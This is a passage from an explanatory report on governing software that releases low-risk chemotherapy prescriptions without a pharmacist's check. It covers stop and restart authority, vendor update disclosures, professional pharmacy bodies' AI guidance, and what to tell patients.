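| Hold one prescription | Any prescriber, nurse or pharmacist | No reason needed beforehand |
| Stop all releases | The senior cancer pharmacist on duty | Takes effect at once, without a manager's consent |
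| Restart releases | Medical director | Only after the clinical safety officer confirms that someone has fixed the cause |
| Review an incident | A panel led by someone outside the pharmacy and the project | The maker supplies records but has no vote |
| Accept an update | Chief pharmacist and clinical safety officer | Re-approval if the update could change which prescriptions go unchecked |

Stopping the software should be easier than restarting it, because a needless stop gives colleagues several hours of extra checks, while a faulty system that nobody dares to stop can send out wrong doses all day. A pharmacist should be able to stop it without proving that anything is wrong.

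The chief pharmacist should have to agree to the cut-off but shouldn't set it alone, because being short of staff is a strong reason to release more prescriptions and fear of blame is a strong reason to release none. The finance department should have no say in the cut-off, though it will have to pay for the extra checks when releases stop.

A maker's disclosures could start from what the American device guidance recommends for the fourth condition. These are the software's purpose and intended patients, the inputs it needs, a plain description of how it works, the data behind it, its test results and any missing information about the patient in question. A pharmacist needs most of this to judge one score. The hospital needs more when the software changes:

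- what has changed, and why
- which drugs, protocols and types of patient the change could affect
- the dates and hospitals that any new training data came from
- test results for the low-risk group, by regimen
- faults and harm that other hospitals have reported
- how to return to the previous version

The maker should send this before the update, and the hospital should have the right to delay it. A statement that performance is unchanged isn't enough. Suppose the hospital runs last year's 6,000 eligible prescriptions through both versions, and each releases 5,000. The new version's 5,000 could still include 300 that the old one held back. Pharmacists should check these 300, which would take about 21 hours at the usual time per check. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate among such prescriptions could be as high as 1%, so the hospital might reasonably keep holding them back.

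### What professional bodies have said

Guidance for pharmacists generally assumes that a pharmacist reads the software's output. In August 2026 the Pharmacists' Defence Association, which represents British pharmacists, advised its members to evaluate AI outputs critically before acting on them (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance*, 2026). The association calls its approach "Professional-in-the-Loop". According to Pharmacy Magazine's *PDA publishes pharmacy AI guidance*, pharmacists must actively oversee decisions that AI may influence, use their professional judgement and remain accountable for those decisions.

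A pharmacist working through a reordered queue can do all of that. Under automatic release, nobody judges the individual prescription, so the approach fits the guidance only if "oversight" can mean setting the rules and auditing the results. Some pharmacists would then be accountable for prescriptions they never saw. The guidance is professional advice, not law, but a court or regulator could take it into account.

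The Royal Pharmaceutical Society also introduced a policy on AI in 2025, according to the UK Clinical Pharmacy Association's *The evolving role of AI in pharmacy*. Among cancer pharmacy bodies, BOPA has an AI advisory group, and one of its co-chairs discussed the group's priorities at the 2026 conference of the Canadian Association of Pharmacy in Oncology (CAPhO). The abstract for the talk, *AI Utilization in Healthcare* (CAPhO, 2026), lists AI-assisted prescription verification and risk stratification among the practical uses of AI. The talk was also due to cover benefits, limits and governance, but the abstract contains no position on releasing prescriptions without a pharmacist.

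In the US, the Hematology/Oncology Pharmacy Association has published an article on its website by three pharmacists, Sosa, Toeniskoetter and Abraham. They want AI to streamline work, reduce errors and automate administrative tasks, but argue that it cannot yet critically evaluate complex clinical decisions. The article represents their own views. The language models it discusses, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old, but its warning that a tool may not transfer between hospitals with different patients and ways of working still applies to newer software.

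In September 2026, the International Society of Oncology Pharmacy Practitioners (ISOPP) asked its members about AI. ISOPP (2026) lists ten replies from six countries. Five of the replies came from Pakistan, so we can't generalise from them to all cancer pharmacists. Most respondents used AI to search literature, summarise evidence or write. One used it for dose checking, expected it to make verification faster and reported no difficulties. No respondent described software that released prescriptions.

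An Australian respondent described a colleague who had used Microsoft's Copilot to look for drug interactions and noted one in the patient's record. Another pharmacist saw the patient on a different day, could find nothing to confirm the interaction and asked the respondent for help. The language model's false alarm took up three pharmacists' time. If Copilot had missed a real interaction, there might have been nothing in the notes to prompt a second check.

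Several respondents asked the society for training and guidance. One wanted universal standards for supervising AI in chemotherapy dosing, and another wanted resources on chemotherapy verification. Two wrote that AI should complement pharmacists' judgement, not replace it, and a third feared total dependency on AI. These comments suggest some demand for rules on supervision, but the society would need a much larger survey to know whether members would accept automatic release.

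### What to tell patients

Under the Scottish guidance, patients must at least learn about the side effects of their treatment, the signs of a drug leaking from a vein, safe handling, waste disposal and who to contact if they become ill. The list doesn't include who checks the prescription, and patients may well assume that a pharmacist does.

Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors in the UK have had to take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. It is unclear whether this duty covers how a hospital organises its checks. Hospitals don't usually tell patients about similar arrangements, such as how many pharmacists are on duty.

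In the imaginary year, leaving the low-risk group unchecked adds one missed serious error for about every 590 prescriptions, so a patient with six released cycles would have roughly a 1% chance of an extra serious error. These figures are invented, but if a hospital's own figures were similar, many patients would want to know about the risk.

Telling patients also has a practical benefit, because the patient is often the only person who knows about an unrecorded change. The hospital could say, "A computer program checks some repeat prescriptions, and no pharmacist looks at them before your treatment. Please tell your nurse about any new symptom or medicine, even if it seems minor."

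Patients could also have the right to ask for a pharmacist's check. If they requested checks on 5% of 5,000 releases, pharmacists would check 250 more prescriptions, which would take about 18 hours a year. The hospital would need to offer this in the languages its patients speak. Otherwise the extra checks would go mostly to confident patients who already report their symptoms, rather than to those whose records have the most gaps.

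If a released prescription causes serious harm, English hospitals have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell the patient what happened and apologise. The hospital should explain that no pharmacist had checked the prescription, even if it believes a pharmacist would also have missed the error.
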